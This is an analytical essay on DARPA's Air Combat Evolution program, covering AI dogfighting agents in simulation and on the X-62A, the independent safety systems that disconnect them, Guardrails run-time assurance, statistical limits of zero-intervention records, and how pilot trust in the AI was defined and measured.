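Much less is public about how Heron's agent worked. In *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Heron vice president Brett Darcey says the company used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the controls to choosing tactics. He says other teams used expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, or hybrid hierarchies. Lockheed's agent was a hierarchy, but its policies and selector were also all trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards that drew on the pilots' knowledge.

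Heron trained more than 100 agents with different goals, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. Another agent then fought each of them repeatedly, so that it would not specialize too much in fighting one kind of opponent. The developers took the idea from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II.

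Bell said in a YouTube Q&A that his agent changed its control settings about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about 50 times, Aviation Today reported. He thought this made its flying smoother and forced it to line up shots that would stay on target for the next few seconds. That is plausible, but Heron and Lockheed differed in so many ways that it is impossible to tell from the final which difference mattered.

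Reports of how much Heron's agent trained vary widely. The Center for Public Integrity says the competing agents practiced in thousands of simulations, DIGIT puts the number for Heron's agent at more than 4 billion, and other accounts put its experience at 12 or 30 years. Bell said Heron planned to publish some details of the training later in 2020, but none of these figures can be traced to a technical account from the company, so they remain unconfirmed.

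Some of these figures can be checked against each other, however. The 4 billion were probably individual decisions, not dogfights. At Bell's rate of ten per second, 4 billion decisions would take 12.7 years, close to the reported 12 years of flying, while 4 billion dogfights in 12 years would have lasted a tenth of a second each. At no more than five minutes a fight, the 4 billion decisions would amount to at least 1.3 million fights. The figure of "thousands" of fights is almost certainly too low, since a single training run of Lockheed's agent involved tens of thousands.

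### Heron's agent against Banger

Heron's agent fought the pilot much as it had fought other agents. It turned toward him at once, flew straight at him while shooting, and veered off at the last moment. In its earlier fights it had sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. It had 213 kills and 16 losses against other agents, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Air Force training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and restrict the angles from which they can fire, partly to avoid collisions and partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly through the debris. The agent had no such rules, and the published scoring did not penalize near misses, so the agent could keep its nose on the target until the gun's minimum range. A pilot used to keeping 500 feet of distance has to start turning away earlier, and he cannot aim while turning.

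Banger began with the maneuvers he had been taught. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," he said between rounds, according to Pressman. In interviews, pilots had told Georgia Tech's team that the way to win was to get behind an opponent and stay there (GTRI, 2020), but Heron's agent often won before either aircraft could get behind the other. Banger lasted longer in each successive fight as he learned how the agent flew. In the fifth, he avoided its early head-on attacks with hard turns, but the agent still shot him down.

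Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, called the agent's aim "superhuman". The agent reacted faster than a person could, and it had exact information about the enemy's position for every correction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's claim that it made adjustments on a "nanosecond level" cannot be right if it changed its controls only ten times a second.

The agent's risk-taking probably helped too. Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that it would take a head-on pass with a 51 percent chance of a kill. That makes sense in a simulator, but if the other 49 percent meant being shot down, an aircraft that took the same chance five times would survive all five only about 3 percent of the time. Bell argued that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective, and he has a point, since real combat does not have training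 rules. He also said Heron could make the agent more cautious, but the version that beat Banger had not been changed in that way.

Lockheed's agent, which received less attention, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. It also took head-on shots, as well as shots from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. Two quite different agents did equally well against a pilot, which suggests that much of their advantage came from what they shared, such as perfect information and a gun that rewarded precise pointing.

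### What the contest left out

Both agents received the enemy aircraft's exact position, speed and attitude directly from the simulator. They did not have to find it with radar, keep it in sight during a turn, or guess what it was about to do. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight. Pilots watch for small changes in the other aircraft's bank, which show where it will go next.

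Banger had to look for his opponent through a low-resolution virtual-reality headset, and fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. APL tried to make the match fairer by displaying information similar to what the agent received. An icon showed him where the enemy aircraft was when he could not see it, and the display flashed red when he was being hit. These aids may have helped, but he still had to read the display and react, while the agent received numbers it had trained on for months.

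The simulation also helped Banger by sparing him the physical strain of flying. In the last fight he made turns at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, which in a real F-16 would have tired him and might have made him black out. The agent stayed within the F-16's limits, but the strain would not have affected it in a real aircraft.

Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample. An agent that wins 55 percent of its fights would win five in a row about one time in 20. The evidence for the agent is somewhat stronger than the score suggests, because Banger never hit it, but he was improving with each fight while the agent could not learn during the match. Breaking Defense reported that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the agents.

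DARPA officials disagreed about how much the trials had proved. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, said when he opened the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek was more cautious, telling reporters, "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone." He said that even if DARPA had a perfect system that day, putting it into a fighter such as the F-16 would take about ten years, and that it would more likely go into an uncrewed aircraft first.

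The results support the premise that AI can do the maneuvering, but only in a dogfight against one opponent whose position the agent always knows. They support it better for drones than for a jet with the battle manager aboard. They provide almost no evidence about the rest of the argument, because Banger had no drones to command and no tanker to protect, and he never gave an agent control of his aircraft. Losing to an agent may have taught him to respect it as an opponent, but he might still not want it to fly an aircraft he is in.

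### Two aircraft against one

In February 2021 the ACE teams moved on to fights in which two AI-controlled F-16s worked together against one enemy. Johns Hopkins APL announced that the F-16s now had missiles for longer ranges as well as guns.

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the only other aircraft was an enemy, so an agent could safely fire at whatever was in front of it. Once an agent had a partner, it might hit that partner, so DARPA allowed agents to fire only when they had a clear line to the target. According to The War Zone, Javorsek called this "exceedingly important" in a confusing fight that included an aircraft with a person aboard.

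Engineers could enforce such a rule by penalizing dangerous shots in training, which makes them rarer, or by having separate software block them. Blocking is more reliable, but only if the software has the partner's position. A simulator can provide the exact position, but in a real fight the software would depend on sensors and radio links.

Neither APL nor The War Zone reports a score for these fights or how often an agent broke the firing rules. Even a high win rate would be hard to interpret, because two aircraft should usually beat one. To show that the agents were cooperating, DARPA would have to compare them with a pair that ignored each other.

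## AI agents flying a real fighter

ACE's agents began flying the X-62A in December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. As in simulation, they moved the stick, rudder and throttle. On an F-16, these controls send requests to a flight-control computer, which moves the surfaces on the wings and tail. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), the airframe is unstable by design, which makes it more agile, and it needs the computer's constant corrections to be flyable. The agents therefore had to decide where to point the jet and how hard to turn, but did not have to learn to keep it steady.

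### How software flies the X-62A

The Test Pilot School has used this aircraft since 1992 to teach students how different designs handle. An upgrade completed in 2022 allowed it to carry AI agents. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air* (2023) lists the upgrade's main parts as a new simulation system from Calspan and two Lockheed Martin programs: one makes the X-62A respond like another aircraft, and the other lets software control it. For the ACE flights, engineers set the X-62A to respond like an ordinary F-16, the aircraft the agents had flown in simulation.

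As in the simulator, the agents also had the advantage of not having to find their opponent. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that they received the opponent's data directly. That came to perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second.

The Air Force kept an older protection in place, a system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Testers call this a safety trip. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that a trip can be "disconcerting" because things seem to keep going wrong for a moment before they improve. But he trusted the system enough to rate every test as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

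The safety pilot can also disconnect the agent. Both protections work independently of the agent, so stopping it doesn't require understanding why it chose a maneuver. The lack of such independent control was one reason machine learning had been kept out of flight-critical systems, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

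Because the protections stayed the same, engineers could change the agents quickly. They retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Hatch (2023) reports in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* that the school's shortest time to fly an updated agent was 14 hours. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that engineers could load new software while the jet waited at the runway, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

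In one four-week period, the team changed more than 30,000 lines of flight-critical software and up to 8 million adjustable numbers in each agent's neural network, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), an interview with the contractor Shield AI. That speed was an achievement, since software changes in flight testing usually take far longer. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a good flight by one version of an agent is only indirect evidence about later versions.

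### The first flights

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights with AI in control between December 1 and 16, 2022. ACE shared these flights with the laboratory's own program, whose agents practiced combat beyond visual range against a simulated opponent. ASDNews reports that AI was in control for more than 17 hours. This is almost certainly the total for all 12 flights, which would average about 1.4 hours per flight, although the wording suggests a single flight.

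ACE's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Johns Hopkins APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. The agents dogfought simulated opponents using simulated weapons, so the team could see how they handled a real jet without risking a collision. Hefron reported no major issues, but in DARPA's February 2023 announcement he noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

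He did not say what they were, but in Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's lead developer later described one problem from its early flights. The developer writes that pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built that limit into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

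Heron's agent had beaten Banger in simulation by flying straight at him while shooting, a tactic the limit now restricted. Engineers also had to add rules against overstressing the airframe. Hefron said the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but without any rules on how "not to break the airplane", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent that obeys both kinds of rule may fight less well than the one that won 5–0, so it had to be tested against a pilot again.

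### The dogfights of September 2023

Over a couple of weeks that September, an AI-controlled X-62A fought ordinary F-16s with human pilots above Edwards. The X-62A began on the defensive, then attacked, and finally flew at its opponent nose to nose. Some fights started with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

Shield AI says its tests had a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, twice the separation that Air Force training rules require. The crews would stop the fight if an aircraft broke either limit. Dogfighting is dangerous even without AI, and Valpiani cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades.

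According to Kohler, the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. This was probably their closing speed, with each flying at about 600. (Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew at Mach 2, which an F-16 can barely reach and could not sustain in a turning fight.) At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. If the agent had turned the wrong way at that point, the safety pilot would have had about a second to notice, decide and react. Safety in the head-on passes therefore depended largely on the agent's training and the distance built into the test, and much less on the safety pilot.

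Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published a win record, which officials withheld for "national security reasons". Hefron added that asking who won missed much of the tests' purpose. A single win percentage would indeed be hard to interpret, because the agents kept changing and some fights began with one side ahead. But a table of results by starting position would have solved that problem, and without one the flights provide little public evidence that an agent can beat a pilot in a real aircraft.

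To qualify for live flight, Shield AI's agents had to win more than 90 percent of their offensive fights and lose fewer than 10 percent of their defensive ones, but the company does not say against whom. In May 2024, an Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader*, said some versions were already beating human pilots, but it gave no number of wins, losses or fights.

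DARPA had originally planned a more complicated live dogfight with four L-39s, the jet trainers that Calspan was to modify. As late as September 2022, Javorsek expected two L-39s to join the X-62A. The F-16 was in some ways a harder test, since it is much faster and can turn far more tightly than an L-39. But four aircraft would have let agents work in pairs, as they had in simulation in 2021, and might have given a pilot aboard another friendly aircraft to direct.

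The X-62A flew these fights without a partner. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Hefron listed a human and an AI pilot fighting together among the milestones still ahead.

### What zero interventions can show

The best-known safety result is that the safety pilots never had to intervene. Kohler writes that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they never had to take control from the AI during the flights beforehand.

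Even so, the monitoring system may have disconnected an agent before the pilot touched anything, and neither Kohler nor Hefron says how often that happened. DARPA did say the agents broke no training rules, but an agent could trigger an automatic disconnection without breaking one, for example by approaching a structural limit. An outsider would need the number of automatic disconnections, as well as the number of times a pilot used the switch, to judge how reliable the agents were.

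Even if both numbers were zero, the sample was small. Suppose the chance of an intervention on any flight is $p$. The chance of $N$ flights in a row without one is then $(1-p)^N$. By the usual 95 percent standard, a perfect record rules out any value of $p$ that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value it leaves standing is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

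The approximation is good once $N$ is larger than about 20.

| Flights in a row without an intervention | Highest intervention rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Defense One and The Aviationist both count 21 flights from December 2022 through September 2023, though Air & Space Forces Magazine says the 21 came before the dogfights, which would make the total somewhat larger. A record of 21 flights is compatible with a pilot having to step in about once every eight flights. The dogfights alone are weaker evidence. If they made up a third of the flights, their record would not rule out an intervention on one flight in three.

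Each flight included several fights, and counting them separately gives a tighter limit on the intervention rate. If each flight had five fights, 105 fights without an intervention would rule out rates above 3 percent per fight. The number of fights is not public, so five is only an illustration, and fights on the same flight with the same agent are not really independent. The calculation also averages over all the agents that flew. The last version may have been much safer than the first, or a late change may have introduced a fault that had not yet appeared.

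Javorsek, by then in charge of operational testing for the F-35, had made a similar argument a year before the dogfights. In his slides for a talk, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), he compared air combat with self-driving cars. Car companies had spent 20 years testing thousands of vehicles over hundreds of millions of miles, with a person on the loop in every car, and had measured progress in miles per disengagement. The Air Force was trying to reach full autonomy with one aircraft and "very few" flight hours. He proposed turning whole squadrons into test aircraft, flying thousands of hours, and measuring hours per disengagement.

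ACE's 21 flights add up to about 30 hours if all were as long as those of December 2022. By the same statistics, that is only enough to show that interventions were probably at least ten hours apart on average. Showing that they were at least 1,000 hours apart would take about 3,000 hours without an intervention. The X-62A took ten months to fly its 30 hours, and at that pace 3,000 hours would take more than 80 years.

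Javorsek also cited an estimate that it would take 275 million miles to prove a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The number comes from a 2016 RAND Corporation study and follows from the same formula. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million. A fleet would have to drive that distance without killing anyone.

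The main advantage of Javorsek's measure is that disengagements are far more common than deaths, so measuring them takes far less testing. But a few thousand hours of flying could show how often pilots step in without showing how often the aircraft would crash. To show that serious accidents were at least 30,000 hours apart, the Air Force would need about 90,000 hours without one.

Disengagements per fight would be more informative than disengagements per hour, because an agent accumulates hours flying level to the test area and back without doing anything difficult. The number of disengagements also depends on the pilot watching the agent. A nervous pilot may disconnect an agent that was about to recover, so a disengagement can be a sign of distrust as well as of failure. An inattentive pilot may miss a mistake that happens to do no harm.

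### Secretary Kendall's flight

On May 2, 2024, Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A with a safety pilot behind him. (FlightGlobal gives the date as May 3.) The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch, provided they reported nothing until the flight was over.

Agents from several companies took turns flying the X-62A. For about an hour it maneuvered against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, reaching more than 550 miles per hour and five times the force of gravity. The jets came within 1,000 feet of each other. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

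Kendall climbed out grinning. He said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. "It's a security risk not to have it," he told the Associated Press. He also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. The AP also quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has warned against "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software".

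Kendall's two remarks are compatible if oversight means that a person chooses the targets or sets the rules beforehand and the AI then decides when to shoot, but not if a person has to approve each shot. Kendall did not specify which kind of oversight he meant, and DARPA had not specified it either when it divided the work between pilot and agent.

His flight also tested very little of what he said he would trust the AI to do. The other F-16 was the only opponent, and everyone involved knew it was the target. The agents did not have to find it with a sensor, tell an enemy from an airliner, or decide whether a shot was worth the risk to people on the ground.

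The ride shows that the test team was confident enough to put the head of the service aboard, and that an agent could fight at five g while its passenger remained able to continue. It is almost no evidence of reliability, because a single flight without an intervention rules out only intervention rates above 95 percent. Kendall was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft, and he had come to Edwards partly to declare his confidence in the technology publicly. General Mark Kelly, who had recently retired as head of Air Combat Command, had set a more relevant standard, which Kendall's confidence could not meet. Kelly said the fighter pilots who would work with such aircraft had to be satisfied that the aircraft were safe and trustworthy.

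### Limits that leave the pilot flying

A safety trip protects the aircraft by ending the test and giving control to a person who is ready for it. This works with a safety pilot, whose job is to watch the agent, but it would work badly with a battle manager, who might be looking at a map of his drones when he had to take control of the jet.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler alternative called Guardrails, which the school tested in September 2024. Guardrails gradually mixes in safer commands as the aircraft nears a limit, instead of disconnecting whoever is flying.

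It does this by repeatedly calculating what would happen if the aircraft began a recovery maneuver, such as returning to level flight, at that moment. Suppose the minimum altitude is 10,000 feet, and a jet diving through 12,000 feet would need 1,500 feet to pull out. It is still 2,000 feet above the limit, but its real margin is only 500 feet. In general, the margin is

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta, x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T, x)\big)\right\}$$

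Here $x$ is the aircraft's current state, including its position, speed and attitude, and $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ is its predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the recovery maneuver. The function $h$ measures how far a state is inside the limit, so the first term is the closest the aircraft would come to breaking it. The second term measures whether, after $T$ seconds, the aircraft would be in a state from which the maneuver could keep it safe indefinitely. While $h_I$ is zero or more, the recovery maneuver can still keep the aircraft within the limit.

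The commands that reach the aircraft are a mixture:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{recovery}}$$

$\lambda$ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, $\lambda$ rises toward 1, until only the recovery commands remain.

Over five flights, a pilot ran 14 tests with limits on altitude, g-force and the area in which he could fly. In some, he deliberately tried to break the limits, but Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. This was a demanding test of the method, although its mathematical guarantee holds only as far as the software's model of the aircraft is accurate. Because a person was flying throughout, the result does not yet show that Guardrails can contain an AI agent, which might find combinations of commands that no pilot would think to try.

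### Missile evasion and live sensors

In autumn 2025, students at the school tested agents that Lockheed Martin had trained to dodge missiles. They flew at least five agents on about six flights, against simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin had trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that a real aircraft's behavior would fall within the range covered in training.

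The agents mostly flew maneuvers that the pilots recognized. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, told Aerospace America about one "extremely nauseating" exception. To turn left, the agent banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, which lifted the crew out of their seats before the aircraft dived.

Such a maneuver would interrupt a battle manager riding in the jet. Engineers could penalize it in training, but that would reduce the agent's chance of escaping.

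In April 2026 the school addressed a different weakness, which was that the agents had to be told where the opponent was. The X-62A carried a Lockheed Martin infrared sensor, which detects other aircraft by their heat. An agent used the sensor's data to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

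This is the best public evidence so far that an agent can fly against a real aircraft using its own jet's sensors. Search notes that infrared sensors can lose a target that does not stand out against the sky. However, an intercept only requires reaching another aircraft, not outmaneuvering one that is fighting back, as in a dogfight. Lockheed gives the number of completed intercepts but not the number attempted, so the success rate cannot be calculated. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the T-38 tried to escape.

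The school also tested stricter safety rules that month with another company's agent aboard, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The school is now adding a new radar to the X-62A, and more elaborate tests are due to resume in early 2027.

### AI in standard F-16s

Until 2026, all of this flying depended on a single, heavily modified aircraft, a limitation VENOM was meant to remove. On July 16, 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a converted F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Contractors developed a kit that connects an agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot turns AI control on or off with a switch.

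The converted F-16s began flying in June, at first to check that the new equipment worked, and the agent took control about a month later, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. DARPA has not said how many hours the agent has flown or how often a pilot has switched it off. A group of converted F-16s is a step toward the fleet that Javorsek wanted. If ten of them each flew 100 hours a year under AI control, they would reach 3,000 hours in three years. For all those hours to count toward the same software, the Air Force would have to avoid changing the agents every night.

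### What the people aboard were doing

The people aboard these flights supervised the AI agents, but none of the published accounts describes anyone managing a battle. During the 2022 and 2023 flights, two pilots sat in the X-62A, switching between agents and judging their performance. A spokesman at Edwards told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in the dogfights, human operators had also locked onto the targets while the AI flew. In the 2026 intercepts, the agent locked onto the targets itself.

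On the missile-evasion flights, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took control again when the agent had escaped the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. In VENOM, the pilot monitors the agent and makes sure the test meets its objectives.

The crew locked onto a target while software flew the jet, which resembles part of what DARPA had in mind and shows that a crew can divide the work with an agent in a real dogfight. But the crew had only one target and no other aircraft to direct.

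DARPA had intended to try part of the battle manager's job in flight. It announced in February 2023 that flights to calibrate pilots' trust in the AI would take place in the X-62A later that year, after earlier trials in L-29 jet trainers. DARPA did not mention these flights in its account of the September dogfights. In its VENOM announcement more than three years later, the agency still said that future tests would "pave the way" for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

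## How trust in the AI was defined and measured

To calibrate a pilot's trust in an AI agent, researchers must know how much he trusts it and how much he should. SoarTech, the contractor for this part of ACE, took its definition of trust from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who define it as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help him reach his goals when the situation is uncertain and he is vulnerable.

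The definition treats trust as an attitude, which a pilot's behavior may not reveal. He may distrust the AI but leave it on because he is too busy to fly, or switch off an AI he trusts because he would rather fly himself. The definition also requires vulnerability. A pilot at a desk loses nothing when his simulated jet crashes, so his behavior there may be a poor guide to what he would do in the air.

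*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a set of SoarTech conference slides, defines trustworthiness as how well the AI performs, or how well people perceive it to perform. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which the pilot defers to the AI when he shouldn't, and too little leads to disuse, in which he doesn't use it when he should. SoarTech wanted to reduce both. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), leaving the AI in control when it is the better flier is as important as taking over when it goes wrong.

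### A rule with three probabilities

For a test of whether a pilot's trust is at the right level, SoarTech borrowed a rule from Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. It compares three probabilities:

- $P_{auto}$ is the chance that the AI will succeed at the task.
- $P_{trust}$ is the pilot's estimate of that chance.
- $P_{man}$ is the chance that the pilot would succeed if he did the task himself.

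In SoarTech's version, the pilot over-trusts the AI if

$$P_{trust} > P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

and under-trusts it if

$$P_{trust} < P_{man} < P_{auto}$$

Suppose success means winning a dogfight:

| AI's real chance | Pilot's estimate of it | Pilot's own chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 75% | Over-trust: he leaves the worse flier in control |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | Under-trust: he takes over from the better flier |
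| 80% | 95% | 60% | Neither: he overrates the AI but is right to rely on it |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | Neither: he overrates the AI but is right to fly himself |

If a pilot thinks the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning a dogfight when the real chance is 80 percent, correcting him would not change who should fly. His mistake could still matter when he is managing a battle, because if he expects to win almost every dogfight, he may send away a drone that he needs for protection.

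Okamura and Yamada's original rule includes a fourth quantity, $\hat{P}_{man}$, the person's estimate of his own chance of success. They use it because people decide whether to rely on a machine by comparing their opinion of it with their opinion of themselves. SoarTech's slides replace this estimate with the pilot's real chance, which can change the result. For example, a pilot might correctly believe that the AI would win 80 percent of the time, but take over because he thinks he would win 90 percent himself, when he would really win 60. The original rule counts this as under-trust. SoarTech's version does not, because his estimate of the AI (80) is higher than his real chance (60). This pilot needs to see his own record, since his view of the AI is already accurate.

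Nobody can observe $P_{trust}$ directly, so Okamura and Yamada assume that a person who relies on the machine rates it above himself. Researchers then only have to work out whether the person or the machine performs better. Because this method treats trust and use as the same thing, it cannot test ACE's premise that trust makes pilots hand over control.

The assumption is also doubtful for a battle manager, who may think he is the better dogfighter but leave the AI on because he has other work. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying $P_{man}$ by a factor, $\gamma$, that is below 1 when the person wants to keep doing something else. If the pilot would win 80 percent of the time, the AI would win 70 percent, and $\gamma$ is 0.8, his adjusted chance is 64 percent, so he is right to let the AI fly. SoarTech's slides don't include this factor, although the purpose of ACE was to free the pilot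 for other work. Without it, a pilot who lets a slightly worse AI fly while he saves a tanker would count as over-trusting.

$P_{man}$ is also hard to estimate. A pilot who has been looking at a map would take over in the middle of a turn he did not start. His chance of winning from there is probably lower than if he had flown the whole fight, and the rule should use that lower figure.

### Warnings in a drone simulator

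Okamura and Yamada tested their rule online with 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each stop, participants could let the drone inspect the road or check a picture themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather but only 50 percent of the time in a storm. People who checked for themselves in a storm were right about 86 percent of the time.

The screen always displayed the drone's current reliability. Participants who had only this display checked 15 percent of the pictures themselves in good weather and 22 percent in the storm, a difference that could have been due to chance. Other participants also got a warning when they relied on the drone in the storm for at least the second time in three stops. Those whose warning read "This choice might not be a good idea" checked 63 percent themselves.

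Taylor reports that every kind of warning improved calibration compared with no warning, but only the written warning did significantly better. People did check manually more often after a red warning sign, a falling tone or a cartoon drone than in good weather. The written warning also made people better at telling damaged roads from intact ones by one statistical measure. Their overall accuracy was 72 percent, against 60 percent without a warning, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The results also leave out 78 people who steered the drone off course and did not finish in time.

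This method would need to be much faster in a dogfight. Stops were about 20 seconds apart, and the software gave a warning only after at least two bad choices. By then, a pilot could have been shot down. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a switch for turning automation on and off could provide the same information continuously.

### SoarTech's displays

SoarTech designed three cues to help pilots judge the AI and tried them in virtual reality. It based them on interviews with pilots, existing cockpit displays and research on trust. The cues appeared in a simulated head-mounted display, so the pilot could see them wherever he turned his head. They had to share a small space with his speed, altitude and heading. A colored ring showed whether the AI or the pilot was flying.

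One cue showed whether the AI assessed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and whether that position was getting better or worse. Pilots found this useful, though some wanted to see it only when the AI was on the defensive. Taylor notes that this preference fits Okamura and Yamada's advice to give a cue only when trust needs correcting. However, trust may not need correcting whenever the AI is on the defensive, because the AI may still have a better chance of escaping than the pilot would, in which case he should not intervene.

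Another cue showed the direction and strength of a turn some seconds in advance, with a spoken warning if the g-forces would exceed a threshold. It was not fully working when pilots evaluated it, and SoarTech expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where the pilot would feel the turn. It could be the most practical of the three cues for a battle manager, who would know when to stop reading and brace himself.

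The remaining cue was an estimate of the AI's chance of winning. "W30: 75" meant a 75 percent chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. Separate software was to calculate this from the AI's past performance in similar situations. Taylor writes that the estimate was hard to compute and had to be reliable to be useful.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If an AI wins about 75 percent of its fights from a given position, estimating that figure to within five percentage points takes about

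$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 288$$

fights from that position. Dividing situations into three positions, three speeds and three altitudes makes 27 combinations, which would take about 7,800 fights. A simulator can produce that many, but the results may not hold in a real jet or, as in the X-62A flights, for the next version of the agent.

The alternative is to have the AI estimate its own chances. This is quicker, but an AI in an unfamiliar situation can be confident and wrong. Taylor thought combining the two methods was probably best, but this depended on the companies that built the agents, which did not all provide equivalent data.

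The agents also reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow, so SoarTech had to slow the displays down. A number averaged over the last three seconds is easier to read, but the information in it is on average a second and a half old.

Even a perfect estimate of the AI's chance of winning would leave out much of what the pilot needs to know. If that chance is 75 percent, the other 25 percent could be mostly stalemates or mostly defeats, and he would be much more likely to step in if they were defeats. He also needs to know his own chance of winning, because the AI's 75 percent is a reason to leave it on only if his own chance is lower.

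Taylor also warns that a display can damage trust even when the AI performs well.

### Disengagements

The displays were meant to adjust a pilot's trust, but researchers also had to measure it. In test flights with the University of Iowa, a pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer and did a mission-management task while an AI agent appeared to fly the plane.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, used three possible indicators of trust: disengagements, how much the pilot checked on the AI, and his mental workload. They also recorded his task performance and checked the indicators against questionnaires. They write that future work would still have to sort the measured trust into over-trust, under-trust and appropriate trust, so the indicators might show how much a pilot trusts the AI without showing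 whether that trust is justified.

The simplest indicator is the average flying time between disengagements, which Javorsek later proposed measuring across whole squadrons. He called it "a major metric for the program" in Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*.

Pilots with good and bad judgment can have the same average time between disengagements. Suppose an AI flies 20 fights and would lose four of them if left on. One pilot switches it off in only those four. Another leaves it on in those four and switches it off in four it would have won. Their averages could be identical, even though the first pilot made no mistakes and the second made eight. To tell them apart, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the AI had kept flying, perhaps by finishing the fight in a simulator.

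A pilot may also disengage the AI because he feels sick or is about to leave the test area. In a two-seat aircraft, he may leave it on because he trusts the safety pilot to rescue him.

### Where the pilot looks

The cross-check ratio measures how much a pilot looks up from other work to check on the AI. Researchers track which way his head is pointing and where his eyes are looking. Javorsek told Aerospace Testing International that they compared how much he looked out of the window with how much time he spent on battle management. In its simplest form, this would be

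$$\text{cross-check ratio} = \frac{\text{time spent looking outside}}{\text{time spent on the battle-management task}}$$

If the pilot spends 15 seconds of a one-minute fight looking outside and 45 seconds on the task, the ratio is one third, whether he takes fifteen one-second glances or one 15-second stare. The glances could be a sensible routine, but during the long stare he could miss something happening to his drones.

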